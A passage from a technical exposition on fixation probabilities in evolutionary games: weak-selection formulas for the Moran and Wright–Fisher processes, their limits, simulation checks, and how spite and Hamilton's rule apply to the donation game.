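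With x₀ = 1/N, the frequency (1 + x₀)/3 corresponds to (N + 1)/3 cooperators. This is the Moran average, although the calculation uses the Wright–Fisher variance. The diffusion approximation leaves out triple mergers, which cannot occur in the Moran process. For the common Prisoner's Dilemma with ten individuals, the approximation gives a fixation probability of 0.0843 to first order, compared with 0.0844 from the Wright–Fisher sum.

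### Results that do not require weak selection

Imhof and Nowak proved in 2006 that if one strategy has the higher fitness in every mixed Wright–Fisher population, its fixation probability from i individuals exceeds i/N for any w above zero. They also derived the one-third law for games in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. In these games, under weak selection in a large population, a strategy's fixation probability from one individual exceeds 1/N if the frequency at which it earns the same payoff as the other strategy is below one third.

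Chumley and colleagues add numerical bounds for the fitter strategy. They prove that its fixation probability lies between two expressions of the form

(1 − λ^i)/(1 − λ^N)

with different values of λ between 0 and 1. Their method, which goes back to Moran, follows the expected value of λ^X instead of X. In the Wright–Fisher process this is easy to calculate one generation ahead:

E(λ^X′) = [1 + p(i)(λ − 1)]^N

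For cooperators in the donation game we use values of λ above 1. If the expected value of λ^X never falls from one generation to the next, its final value, 1 + ρ_C(λ^N − 1), is at least its initial value, λ. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

ρ_C ≥ (λ − 1)/(λ^N − 1)

A value of λ for which the expectation never rises gives an upper bound of the same form. In the worked example with exponential fitness, suitable values of λ just above and just below exp(2wΔ) place ρ_C between 0.0884 and 0.0885. Kimura's approximation is therefore accurate even for ten individuals at this selection intensity.

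Kimura's diffusion approximation is less accurate when selection is strong. Chumley and colleagues point out that it assumes large populations and small steps. They prove that in a very large population, i individuals of a fitter strategy take over with probability 1 − z^i, where z is the probability that one individual's lineage dies out. For a lone defector with c = 1, w = 1 and exponential fitness, the probability of taking over is 0.917, whereas the diffusion formula gives 0.865.

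### Haldane's formula

In a very large population, a single mutant with a small relative advantage s takes over with probability about 2s/V (Haldane's formula), where V is the variance in offspring number. The formula is derived from the early phase, when the mutant's descendants are too rare to compete with one another.

Let h be the probability that the lineage survives this phase. The lineage dies out only if the lineages of all the offspring do. With n offspring, this happens with probability (1 − h)^n, which is approximately 1 − nh + n(n − 1)h²/2. The average of n is 1 + s and the average of n(n − 1) is close to V, so

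1 − h ≈ 1 − (1 + s)h + Vh²/2

and therefore h ≈ 2s/V. Once the mutants are numerous, chance is unlikely to eliminate them. With V ≈ 1 the formula gives 2s for the Wright–Fisher process, and with V ≈ 2 it gives s for the Moran process, so the factor of two appears here as well.

A lone defector in the donation game has an advantage of s ≈ wΔ. Haldane's formula applies to it only if the population is large enough for Ns to be well above 1. The table shows ρ_D in the Wright–Fisher process for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01:

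| Population size | First-order formula | Kimura's formula | Haldane's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0234 | 0.0206 |
| 1,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

At N = 10, Haldane's formula gives less than the neutral value of 0.1, even though the defector has an advantage. At N = 1,000, Haldane's formula is nearly correct, while the first-order formula is too low by almost half. Kimura's formula is accurate in both cases. For a lone cooperator, the reasoning behind Haldane's formula gives a probability of zero, because a lineage that averages fewer than one offspring per individual cannot survive indefinitely in a very large population.

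*Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* proves the formula for a class of exchangeable models, also called Cannings models. The proof covers selective advantages that shrink more slowly than 1/√N as the population size N grows. An earlier companion paper covers advantages that shrink faster than 1/√N but more slowly than 1/N. The later paper conjectures that the formula also holds for advantages that shrink at the rate 1/√N.

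The introduction to *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* also quotes a result by Lessard and Ladret for fixed N, ρ ≈ 1/N + 2s/V when s is close to zero. The summed-change identity shows that the coefficient should be half as large in a large population, giving ρ ≈ 1/N + s/V. The term 2s/V is also too large in a Wright–Fisher population of two, where V = 1/2. The quoted formula gives a slope of 4 at s = 0, but the exact fixation probability, 1/[1 + (1 − s)²], has a slope of 1/2 there. The coefficient 2 applies when Ns is large.

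### Highly skewed family sizes

Haldane's formula requires the variance in offspring number to stay finite as the population grows. In some species, such as fish that release millions of eggs, a single parent may produce a sizeable share of the next generation.

*On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele* (2023) studies such populations with a parameter α between 1 and 2, where lower values mean more extreme differences in family size. For a large population and moderate selection, it proves that an advantageous mutant takes over with probability

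ρ ≈ (αs)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 2, this becomes 2s, Haldane's result for V = 1. For α = 1.5 the probability is (1.5s)², so doubling s makes fixation four times as likely. With s = 0.01, the probability is 0.000225 instead of 0.02, so only about one such mutant in 4,444 fixes.

The diffusion approximation also fails in these populations, because the frequency of a type can change greatly in a single generation. The summed-change method still gives the first-order effect for a fixed population size, since it requires only the expected changes and the neutral ancestry. Lessard cites this as an advantage of the method.

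Skewed family sizes also alter the one-third law. When one parent has a very large family, three ancestral lines often merge at once, which lowers q. In the model with parameter α, q = α/[2(1 + α)] in large populations, which gives 0.3 for α = 1.5. If the expected change under selection keeps the same form as in the Wright–Fisher process, a rare strategy at this α needs the higher payoff at a frequency of 30 per cent instead of one third. The donation game has no such threshold because defectors earn more at every frequency.

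### Death–birth updating

In death–birth updating with selection on birth, a random individual dies first and the others compete to fill the vacancy in proportion to their fitness. The number of cooperators changes by at most one, so the exact Moran formula still applies, but with a different ratio γ_i. If the dying individual cannot replace itself,

T⁺(i) = [(N − i)/N] × i f_C / [i f_C + (N − i − 1) f_D]

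T⁻(i) = [i/N] × (N − i) f_D / [(i − 1) f_C + (N − i) f_D]

The denominators differ because each leaves out the individual that has just died. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

γ_i = (f_D/f_C) × [i f_C + (N − i − 1) f_D] / [(i − 1) f_C + (N − i) f_D]

The second fraction is slightly below 1 when defectors are fitter. If a cooperator dies, it leaves one fewer weak competitor, and if a defector dies, it leaves one fewer strong one. Cooperators therefore face weaker competition for the vacancies they need to gain. To first order in w,

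γ_i ≈ 1 + wΔ(N − 2)/(N − 1)

The deviation of the fixation probability from 1/N is thus (N − 2)/(N − 1) times the Moran value, or 8/9 for N = 10, which agrees with the network formula when everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. The first-order results for the worked example are:

| Update rule | ρ_C | ρ_D |
|---|---|---|
| Wright–Fisher | 0.0880 | 0.1120 |
| Moran or pairwise comparison | 0.0940 | 0.1060 |
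| Death–birth, selection on birth, no self-replacement | 0.0947 | 0.1053 |

For N = 2 the correction factor is zero because the survivor always fills the vacancy, whatever its fitness. Each type therefore reaches fixation with probability 1/2.

Pires and Broom give a more general correction that allows self-replacement. Let a₀ be the weight with which an individual can replace itself and a₁ the weight with which it can replace each of the others. Their first-order correction factor is

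1 + (a₀ − a₁)/(a₁N + a₀ − a₁)

In their model the weights satisfy a₀ + (N − 1)a₁ = 1, so the denominator is 1 and the factor simplifies to 1 + a₀ − a₁. Without self-replacement, a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1/(N − 1), which gives (N − 2)/(N − 1) again. If an individual is as likely to replace itself as any other, the factor is 1 and we recover the Moran result.

The same correction applies when a random individual reproduces first and selection then affects who dies. In both cases, for any population larger than two, the correction multiplies the first-order effects on ρ_C and ρ_D by the same positive number, so their signs stay the same.

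Self-replacement can also strengthen selection. Pires and Broom consider individuals who move at random between sites and, when alone, can replace only themselves. With ten individuals and ten sites, each is alone 39 per cent of the time, and the correction factor is 1.32. In a large population with an average of Q individuals per site, the factor is approximately 1 + exp(−Q). It exceeds 1 when the population size N is larger than exp(Q), which is about 20 for an average of three individuals per site and about 148 for five.

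## Checking that selection is weak enough and that the numbers are right

The first-order formulas give an answer for any w, but for some values it is badly wrong. They are accurate when NwΔ is well below 1, which a small w does not guarantee. In the table, only the population size changes, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01 throughout. The exact values are for the Moran process with exponential fitness.

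| N | NwΔ | ρ_C, first-order | ρ_C, exact | ρ_D, first-order | ρ_D, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.0940 | 0.0941 | 0.1060 | 0.1061 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.0049 | 0.0057 | 0.0151 | 0.0159 |
| 1,000 | 10.03 | −0.0040 | 0.00000044 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |

At N = 1,000 the formula gives a cooperator a negative probability of taking over, so it has clearly failed. Its value for a defector, 0.0060, is 40 per cent too low, but this error is easier to miss because the value looks reasonable. The formula can also be far off before it turns negative. At N = 198 it gives a cooperator a probability of exactly 0, while the true value is 0.0016.

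### Why a small w is not enough

A defector's fitness is only about 1 per cent higher than a cooperator's in all three populations. But the exact formula multiplies together as many as N − 1 ratios of defector to cooperator fitness, so this small advantage compounds. At N = 1,000, the longest product is exp(10.02), or about 22,500. The first-order formula approximates this product as 1 + 10.02 = 11.02.

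We can estimate the error from the ratio of the second-order term in w to the first-order term, which is (N − 2)wΔ/6. This ratio is 1.8 per cent for N = 10, 17 per cent for N = 100 and 167 per cent for N = 1,000. If NwΔ is at most 0.3, the error in the deviation from 1/N is at most about 5 per cent, and the error in ρ_C is about 1 per cent. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires w below 0.0029 for N = 100 and below 0.0003 for N = 1,000.

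The second-order term helps when NwΔ is near 1. For N = 100, it raises the estimates to 0.0058 for ρ_C and 0.0160 for ρ_D, close to the exact values. For N = 1,000, it changes ρ_C from −0.0040 to 0.0043, which is about 10,000 times too high. Further terms would not help there, because the series in powers of w converges only when NwΔ is below 2π, which at w = 0.01 requires a population of 625 or less.

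The second-order coefficient for pairwise comparison printed in Wu and colleagues' *Universality of weak selection* is missing a factor of 1/N. For N = 10, this makes the second-order term ten times too large.

The condition includes Δ because the strength of selection depends on the scale of the payoffs as well as on w. With b = 300 and c = 100, the same w = 0.01 gives NwΔ = 13 in a population of ten.

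The formula's accuracy also depends on the starting composition. Braga and colleagues state that fitness effects must be smaller than order 1/N, but in their simulations the formula for constant fitness remained accurate even when one type's advantage exceeded 1/N. They ran 100,000 simulations for each fitness value, starting with four types that each made up a quarter of a population of 100. The equal starting frequencies probably helped. With two types, the second-order term is proportional to 1 − 2x, where x is the initial frequency, so it disappears when each type makes up half the population. If 50 out of 100 individuals cooperate in the donation game at w = 0.01, the first-order formula gives cooperators a 37.1 per cent chance of taking over, and the exact value is 37.4 per cent. For a lone cooperator in the same population, the formula's result is 15 per cent too low.

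### Two orders of limits

Many published results are for populations that are large and selection that is weak. These are two separate limits, and the result can depend on which one we take first. Sample and Allen give formal definitions of the two orders:

- In the wN limit, we choose a large N first and then make w as small as that N requires.
- In the Nw limit, we choose a small w first and then make N as large as that w requires.

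NwΔ therefore approaches 0 in the first case and infinity in the second.

For the donation game in the wN limit, the fixation probabilities are

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − wc/2

ρ_D ≈ 1/N + wc/2

These are the first-order Moran formulas without the contribution of b, which disappears because b/(N − 1) approaches 0.

In the Nw limit, ρ_C approaches 0, because a lineage with a constant disadvantage dies out in a very large population. A lone defector has a payoff advantage of c over the cooperators, so

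ρ_D ≈ w(T − R) = wc

With c = 1 and w = 0.01 this is 0.01. The exact limit is 1 − exp(−0.01) = 0.00995 for exponential fitness and 0.01/1.02 = 0.0098 for the linear map 1 − w + wπ. The 0.0100 in the table for N = 1,000 is already close to both.

A graph of fixation probability against a mutant's fitness advantage shows how the two orders are related. For a fixed N, the graph is a smooth curve, and the first-order formula is its tangent at zero advantage. As N grows, the curve bends more sharply near that point and approaches two straight lines, one flat for disadvantageous mutants and one with slope 1 for advantageous ones. The tangent has slope 1/2, the average of the two, so in a large population the first-order formula gives defectors a fixation probability of only wc/2 and cooperators a negative one.

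In the donation game, both orders of taking the limits give ρ_C < 1/N < ρ_D. In other games, whether a fixation probability exceeds 1/N can depend on the order. In the wN limit, the condition for ρ_C > 1/N is R + 2S > T + 2P. In the Nw limit, Sample and Allen find that, apart from borderline cases, ρ_C > 1/N requires both S > P and R + S ≥ T + P. The condition for ρ_C > ρ_D is the same in both limits.

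In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, tit-for-tat's threshold of three rounds for a very large population applies only in the wN limit. In the Nw limit, selection opposes tit-for-tat replacing defectors however long the games are, because a lone tit-for-tat player always loses the first round to a defector. With ten rounds, tit-for-tat players earn less than defectors until they make up about 6 per cent of the population. In a population of a million, their number would have to grow from one to about 59,000 by chance. This is possible if selection is weak enough for that population size, but at a fixed w it becomes less likely as N increases.

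### Between the two limits

A real population has a particular N and w, so we need to know which limit describes it better. Chalub and Souza study models in which the strength of selection shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) as the population grows. If α is above 1, chance dominates, a regime they call quasi-neutral. If α is between 0 and 1, selection dominates, and at α = 1 the two remain in balance.

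In the balanced regime NwΔ approaches a constant, which we can call k. The exact formulas for the donation game then become

Nρ_C ≈ k/(exp(k) − 1)

Nρ_D ≈ k/(1 − exp(−k))

For k = 1, a cooperator reaches fixation 0.58 times as often as a neutral mutant, and a defector 1.58 times as often. These ratios hold for a population of 100 with w near 0.01 and for a population of a million with w near one in a million. We can therefore simulate the smaller population to learn about the larger one, provided we keep NwΔ the same. If we instead used the larger population's w, selection would be far too weak in the smaller one.

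Chalub and Souza's main question is when the Moran process leads to the same long-term outcome as the replicator equation. Suppose that 90 per cent of the population cooperates at the start, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01. The replicator equation predicts that cooperators disappear. In the Moran process with exponential fitness, their chance of taking over is:

| N | Chance that cooperators take over |
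|---|---|
| 10 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 0.848 |
| 1,000 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 |

With ten individuals the result is close to the neutral value of 0.9, and the replicator equation is almost useless as a forecast, but with 10,000 the equation is almost always right. The donation game is an easy case because its replicator equation has no stable mixture of types. Chalub and Souza show that some such mixtures have no lasting counterpart in the Moran process, even in a large population.

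They also give error estimates for a continuous approximation to the fixation probability that replaces the logarithms of fitness ratios with payoff differences. With fitness of the form 1 + wπ, each step contributes an error of order w², and these errors accumulate over N steps to order Nw², so w must be small compared with 1/√N. With exponential fitness, the logarithm of the fitness ratio is exactly w times the payoff difference, and for the donation game the error is only of order w².

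### When selection is not weak

For two types in the Moran process, the exact formula works at any selection intensity. It is harder to tell whether a qualitative conclusion from weak selection, such as which strategy does best, still holds when selection is stronger. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) examine this in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* by ranking strategies by their long-run abundance, which is the share of time the whole population uses each strategy when mutations are rare.

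In a two-player game with two strategies, the ranking of the strategies is the same at every selection intensity under any rule in which people imitate others based on payoff differences. The Moran process with linear fitness can be an exception if some payoffs are negative and w is near its maximum. The donation game has a negative payoff, but defectors have higher fitness than cooperators in every mixed population, so ρ_D exceeds ρ_C for any permitted w.

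The abundances themselves can change greatly. At w = 0.01 and with exponential fitness, the population consists entirely of cooperators 47 per cent of the time if N = 10, 26.5 per cent if N = 100 and 0.004 per cent if N = 1,000. The invariance also applies only to the comparison between ρ_C and ρ_D. The comparison with 1/N can change even with two strategies, as the tit-for-tat example shows.

With three strategies, the ranking by abundance can change as selection gets stronger. The 2013 article gives the example of a public goods game where cooperators contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone, defectors contribute nothing, and punishers contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most abundant type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate intensities. This happens with both linear and exponential fitness.

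The article also proves that checking only zero and infinite selection intensity is not enough. For a broad class of imitation rules and a large enough population, one can choose any selection intensity and construct a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks at that intensity, even though all three are equally abundant at both extremes. When the researchers drew the nine payoffs at random, about a quarter of the games had at least one change of rank, and the proportion rose quickly with the number of strategies.

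Under weak selection, the results of all the pairwise contests add up, so a large advantage over one opponent can offset a small disadvantage against another. Under strong selection, only the winner of each contest matters, because the losing strategy almost never replaces it. This offsetting requires at least three strategies, since two strategies have only one contest between them.

The ranking of the two strategies can also change in a game with three or more players, depending on the imitation rule. The 2013 article compares two such rules, the Fermi function and a rescaled error function, which look almost the same when the copying probability is plotted against the payoff difference. The ranking never changes with the Fermi function, but it does with the rescaled error function in one three-player game. Under strong selection, the result depends on how quickly the probability of copying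 a much worse-off player approaches zero, which differs greatly between the two functions.

### Approximations for stronger selection

The diffusion approximation works for a wider range of selection strengths than the first-order formula, but it also becomes inaccurate when selection is too strong. For games with a mixed equilibrium, Mobilia and Assaf (2009) find in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* that a common version of the approximation, which treats selection as linear around this equilibrium, is accurate only when w is much smaller than 1/√N.

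Their alternative is a large-fluctuation method from physics called WKB, after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin. It writes the unknown probability as the exponential of N times a smooth function and solves for that function. This works well for rare events, whose probabilities shrink exponentially as the population grows. The diffusion approximation gets that function slightly wrong, so its error in the exponent grows in proportion to N.

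Mobilia and Assaf test the diffusion approximation and the WKB method on a coordination game, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, with N = 100. At w = 0.1, the diffusion approximation is off by about 7 per cent when the mutant type is rare. At w = 0.75, its errors are exponentially large, while the WKB result still matches the numerical solution. The WKB method requires w to be much larger than 1/N, so it cannot replace the first-order formula when selection is weak.

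The diffusion approximation stays accurate under stronger selection in the donation game than in games with a mixed equilibrium, because it doesn't require linearising around one. Under exponential fitness, it replaces wΔ in the exact Moran formula with 2 tanh(wΔ/2). The two differ by about (wΔ)³/12, which changes the exponent by N(wΔ)³/12. For N = 1,000 and w = 0.01, this change is less than 0.0001. For N = 100 and w = 0.5, it is about 1.1, and the approximation gives roughly three times a cooperator's true fixation probability of 3 × 10⁻²³. For the donation game, the exact formula is simpler than either approximation. The WKB method is more useful for processes without an exact solution, such as games with three strategies.

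### Bounds for the Wright–Fisher process

For the Wright–Fisher process, we can use the bounds of Chumley and colleagues to check the first-order result at any selection intensity, without simulation. Suppose the ratio of the less fit type's fitness to the fitter type's always lies between α and γ, both below 1. Then one individual of the fitter type fixes with probability at least (1 − λ)/(1 − λ^N), where λ = exp(−2(1 − γ)), and at most the same expression with λ = exp(−2(1 − α)/α).

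The proof uses only the fitness ratio. In the donation game with exponential fitness this ratio is always exp(−wΔ), so α and γ are equal and the bounds are close together. The bounds for ρ_C follow from the chance that N − 1 defectors take over, which uses λ^(N−1) in place of λ in the numerator. For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01 we get:

| N | ρ_C, first-order | ρ_C, bounds | ρ_D, first-order | ρ_D, bounds |
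|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0880 | 0.0884 to 0.0885 | 0.1120 | 0.1123 to 0.1125 |
| 100 | −0.0002 | 0.00302 to 0.00306 | 0.0202 | 0.0233 to 0.0235 |
| 1,000 | −0.0090 | 3.6 to 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0110 | 0.0198 to 0.0200 |

Selection has twice the effect on fixation in the Wright–Fisher process as in the Moran process, so 2NwΔ must be well below 1. At N = 100, the first-order Wright–Fisher formula gives a negative fixation probability for a cooperator, while the Moran formula gives a positive one.

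Once a population is moderately large, its size has little effect on the probability that a single fitter mutant's lineage dies out. Chumley and colleagues estimated this probability by simulating Wright–Fisher populations at w = 0.3, in a game where one strategy always does better. It was 0.698 for N = 10, 0.591 for N = 100 and 0.578 for N = 10,000, compared with a theoretical limit of 0.577.

### Checking the arithmetic

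Several quick tests can catch mistakes in a formula or program before any simulation:

- At w = 0, both fixation probabilities must equal 1/N.
- At N = 2, the Moran result must be 1/(1 + f_D/f_C).
- The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C must equal the product of all N − 1 fitness ratios.
- Dividing 1/N − ρ_C by w must give a value that approaches the first-order slope as w shrinks. For N = 10 the slope is 0.6, and the exact formula gives 0.589 at w = 0.01 and 0.599 at w = 0.001.

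The last test is good at revealing a missing factor of two.

In double-precision arithmetic, exp(NwΔ) overflows when NwΔ exceeds about 709. Dividing the numerator and denominator of ρ_C by exp(NwΔ) avoids this. When wΔ is tiny, subtracting 1 from exp(wΔ) loses precision, so it is better to use the function for exp(x) − 1 that most mathematical libraries provide.

### Simulating the Moran process

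A simulation checks the derivation independently, because it needs only the rules for payoffs, births and deaths:

1. Start with one cooperator and N − 1 defectors.
2. Calculate the average payoff and fitness of each type for the current number of cooperators.
3. Choose a parent in proportion to fitness and, independently, a random individual to die. Replace the dead individual with a copy of the parent.
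4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 0 or N cooperators, and record which type has taken over.
5. Repeat the whole run many times. The share of runs that end with N cooperators is the estimate of ρ_C.

To estimate ρ_D, start with one defector and count the runs that end with no cooperators.

Near neutrality, a run with N = 10 takes about 28 steps on average, of which only nine change the number of cooperators. We can skip the others without affecting the result by adding a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + f_D/f_C) and removing one otherwise. In the worked example with exponential fitness, this probability is 49.67 per cent at every step.

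The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the fixation probability and M the number of runs. To separate 0.094 from the neutral value of 0.100 by three standard errors, the standard error must be 0.002. With p = 0.1, this requires

M = 0.1 × 0.9/0.002² = 22,500 runs.

Even then, the estimated gap will be smaller than three standard errors about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to land above 0.094 as below. With 62,500 runs, the expected gap is five standard errors, and the estimated gap will exceed three standard errors about 98 per cent of the time.

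Weaker selection requires more runs, since halving w halves the gap and quadruples M. Larger populations also need more runs if NwΔ stays the same. For N = 1,000 and NwΔ = 0.1, the gap is 0.00005, and it takes about 3.6 million runs for that to equal three standard errors. The conditions that make the first-order formula accurate therefore also make it hard to confirm by simulation. It would take about 60 million runs to distinguish the first-order value of 0.0940 from the exact value of 0.0941, so it makes more sense to compare the simulation with the exact value.

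A simulation with a mistake in it can also agree with the theory. Suppose a program wrongly lets individuals play against themselves, which changes Δ from 4/3 to 1. With exponential fitness and w = 0.01, ρ_C becomes 0.0956 instead of 0.0941, and detecting the difference at three standard errors takes about 365,000 runs. At w = 0.1, ρ_C becomes 0.0612 instead of 0.0511, and about 4,200 runs are enough. The exact formula holds at both intensities, so it is best to test a program under stronger selection first.

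### A published comparison

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, compared simulated fixation probabilities in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the exact Moran formula. They simulated every pairing of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. Each simulation started with one, half or all but one of the individuals playing a given strategy. Individuals reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, with no background fitness, so selection was much stronger than in the worked example.

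The comparison covered selected pairs of strategies, including unconditional defection against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When both strategies were deterministic, the simulations matched the formula at all three starting points.

The agreement was poor for strategies that choose some moves at random. The formula assumes that each pairing always produces the same payoffs, but random moves make the payoffs vary from one match to the next. Using average payoffs does not give the right answer, because the chance of reproducing depends on a ratio of payoffs, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Unconditional cooperators and defectors make no random choices, so this problem does not arise in the donation game when everyone plays everyone else.

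## Why defectors are favoured

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator lowers its own payoff by helping its competitors and receives none of the benefit it provides. We can see this by comparing what one cooperator and one defector in the same population earn from each partner.

### Benefits cancel, but the cost does not

Suppose that five of the ten individuals in the worked example cooperate. Any cooperator and any defector then have eight partners in common, four of each type, and they also play each other. Their total payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 are:

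| Partners | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shared cooperators | 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 |
| Four shared defectors | 4 × (−1) = −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Each other | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total from nine games | 3 | 15 | 12 |

The four shared cooperators each give 3 to both individuals, so these benefits cancel. The cooperator loses 1 in each of its nine games, which accounts for 9 of the 12 units. The other 3 units are the benefit that the cooperator gives the defector, which the defector does not return. Dividing the 12 units by nine games gives the payoff deficit Δ = 4/3, which is the sum of the cost c = 1 and b/(N − 1) = 1/3.

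In a very large population, the game a cooperator and a defector play against each other is a negligible share of all their games, so b disappears from the replicator equation and only c remains.

*A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) separates the effects of an individual's own behaviour on its fitness from those of its "interaction environment", meaning the behaviour of the others it meets. Altruism can evolve only with assortment, in which individuals with the cooperative genotype receive more help than others do. Let e_C be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners and e_D the share among a defector's. In the donation game, cooperators earn more than defectors if

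b(e_C − e_D) > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators need a share of cooperative partners at least a third higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In a well-mixed population, the difference is

e_C − e_D = (i − 1)/(N − 1) − i/(N − 1) = −1/(N − 1)

or −1/9 for N = 10. A larger benefit therefore makes the comparison worse for cooperators.

### Relative payoff in a small population

When a cooperator switches to defection, its own average payoff rises by c, and the average payoff of every other individual falls by b/(N − 1). Because the population size is fixed, reproductive success depends on relative payoff, so both changes help the individual that switched. In the worked example, it gains 1 and each of the nine others loses 1/3, so its payoff rises by 4/3 relative to theirs.

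Selection can favour defectors even when defecting lowers their own payoff, provided it lowers others' payoffs more. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, discuss a public goods game in which the whole population forms one group. Each contributor pays 1 into a pool, and all N members receive an equal share of r times the total. For N = 10 and r = 20, everyone earns 19 if all contribute. If one individual stops contributing, its payoff falls to 18, but the contributors' payoffs fall to 17. Contributing therefore maximises an individual's own payoff, but selection favours the non-contributor because it earns more than its competitors.

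In the donation game, the relative importance of cost and benefit depends on population size. To first order in w, the Moran formula lowers ρ_C by a fraction wc(N − 1)/2 of its neutral value because of the cost and by wb/2 because of the benefit. For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, these reductions are:

| N | Reduction due to c | Reduction due to b | Share of the total due to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 75% |
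| 10 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1.5% | 3% |

The reduction due to b is the same at every population size. A larger population makes the payoff difference b/(N − 1) smaller, but a mutant's descendants must also pass through more mixed compositions to take over, and the two effects cancel. The cost does not shrink as the population grows, so it dominates in large populations.

In Taylor and colleagues' game with the free gift, the fitness difference approaches zero as the population grows. This fits their description of spite as irrelevant in large populations and decisive in small ones. But the donor's fixation probability, 1/(2N), is half the neutral value at every population size.

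### Hamilton's rule with negative relatedness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a general condition for the evolution of social behaviour. Selection favours a behaviour if

RB > C

where C is the cost to the individual that performs it, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness. Relatedness can be negative because it measures genetic similarity compared with an average:

R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

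Q is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry identical genes, and Q̄ is the average of Q over a reference population.

In 1970, Hamilton suggested measuring similarity relative to the whole population, including the actor. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show what this means when partners are random. The actor makes up 1/N of the population and is identical to itself, so

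Q̄ = 1/N + (N − 1)Q/N

The average is higher than Q, and the formula for relatedness becomes

R = [−(1 − Q)/N] / [(N − 1)(1 − Q)/N] = −1/(N − 1)

This equals the difference e_C − e_D between the two types' interaction environments. With B = b and C = c, Hamilton's rule gives

RB − C = −b/(N − 1) − c = −Δ

The payoff deficit is therefore the expression in Hamilton's condition, RB − C, with the sign reversed. For the worked example, RB − C = −(1/9) × 3 − 1 = −4/3. Because R is negative, no positive benefit can make RB − C positive.

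If the benefit is negative, selection favours paying to harm others whenever the loss inflicted exceeds N − 1 times the cost. Suppose an individual in a population of ten pays 1 to inflict a loss of 12 on each partner. Then Δ = 1 − 12/9 = −1/3, and at w = 0.01 the first-order Moran formula gives a lone harmful mutant a fixation probability of 0.1015, slightly above 1/N = 0.1.

Research on population structure expresses the same result as a critical benefit-to-cost ratio. According to *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, weak selection increases a cooperator's fixation probability only if this critical ratio is positive and b/c exceeds it. In a well-mixed population, the critical ratio is −(N − 1), or −9 for N = 10. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) interprets a negative critical ratio as a sign that selection can favour spite, where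 b is negative and c is positive. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* lists the complete graph, where all individuals are neighbours, among the structures on which cooperation cannot evolve in the donation game.

### Is it really spite?

Biologists disagree about whether to call this effect spite. Patel and colleagues reserve the word for behaviour that reduces the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient, measured by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Harming others indiscriminately reduces the competition faced by the actor's own offspring, so more of them survive. Patel and colleagues count this as a direct benefit and therefore call the behaviour selfish.

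We can apply their accounting to a cooperator in the worked example. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the others' combined payoff by 3, so total payoff rises by 2. Because population size is fixed, we subtract the average gain of 2/10 from every individual, so the cooperator's net loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. At w = 0.01 this is 0.012 offspring, the same as the expected change for a lone cooperator in one Wright–Fisher generation.

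In this calculation, the full disadvantage is a direct cost to the cooperator, whose relatedness to random partners is zero. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* also gives random partners a relatedness of zero, because it measures similarity relative to pairs of different individuals. The choice of reference population changes how we divide the effect between cost and relatedness, but not the effect itself.

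The classification matters more for explaining behaviour in nature. Knowlton and Parker suggested in 1979 that animals might hold larger territories than they need in order to exclude others spitefully. Patel and colleagues reanalyse this model and find the same optimal territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the reproductive cost of each additional unit of territory and N is the population size. Halving the population doubles the optimal size, because the owner's offspring then receive a larger share of the benefit from reduced competition. Patel and colleagues conclude that large territories evolve for this direct benefit and that true spite requires individuals to direct harm at less related members of the group. Krupp proposed classifying behaviour by its primary effects only, which would make a costly oversized territory spiteful.

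Male fig wasps may be a real example of the effect of small numbers. They fight over females inside a fig, and fight much more intensely when there are fewer males. Patel and colleagues consider this extreme selfishness if the males do not distinguish relatives from others. The paper also repeats Hamilton's point that very small populations tend to die out, which makes such behaviour hard to observe in them.

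### When population size reverses the result

The advantage of harming competitors can outweigh an ordinary payoff advantage in a small population. Taylor and colleagues give an example with these payoffs:

| Payoff to the player on the left | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

A earns more than B against either partner, so A takes over an infinite population from any mixed starting point. But A also gives its partner about 2 more than B does, so in a population of one A and one B, A earns 1.02 and B earns 3.

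The two effects appear separately in the payoff differences:

- When one B player is among A players, A's average payoff exceeds B's by 0.1 − 2.08/(N − 1).
- When one A player is among B players, it exceeds B's by 0.02 − 2/(N − 1).

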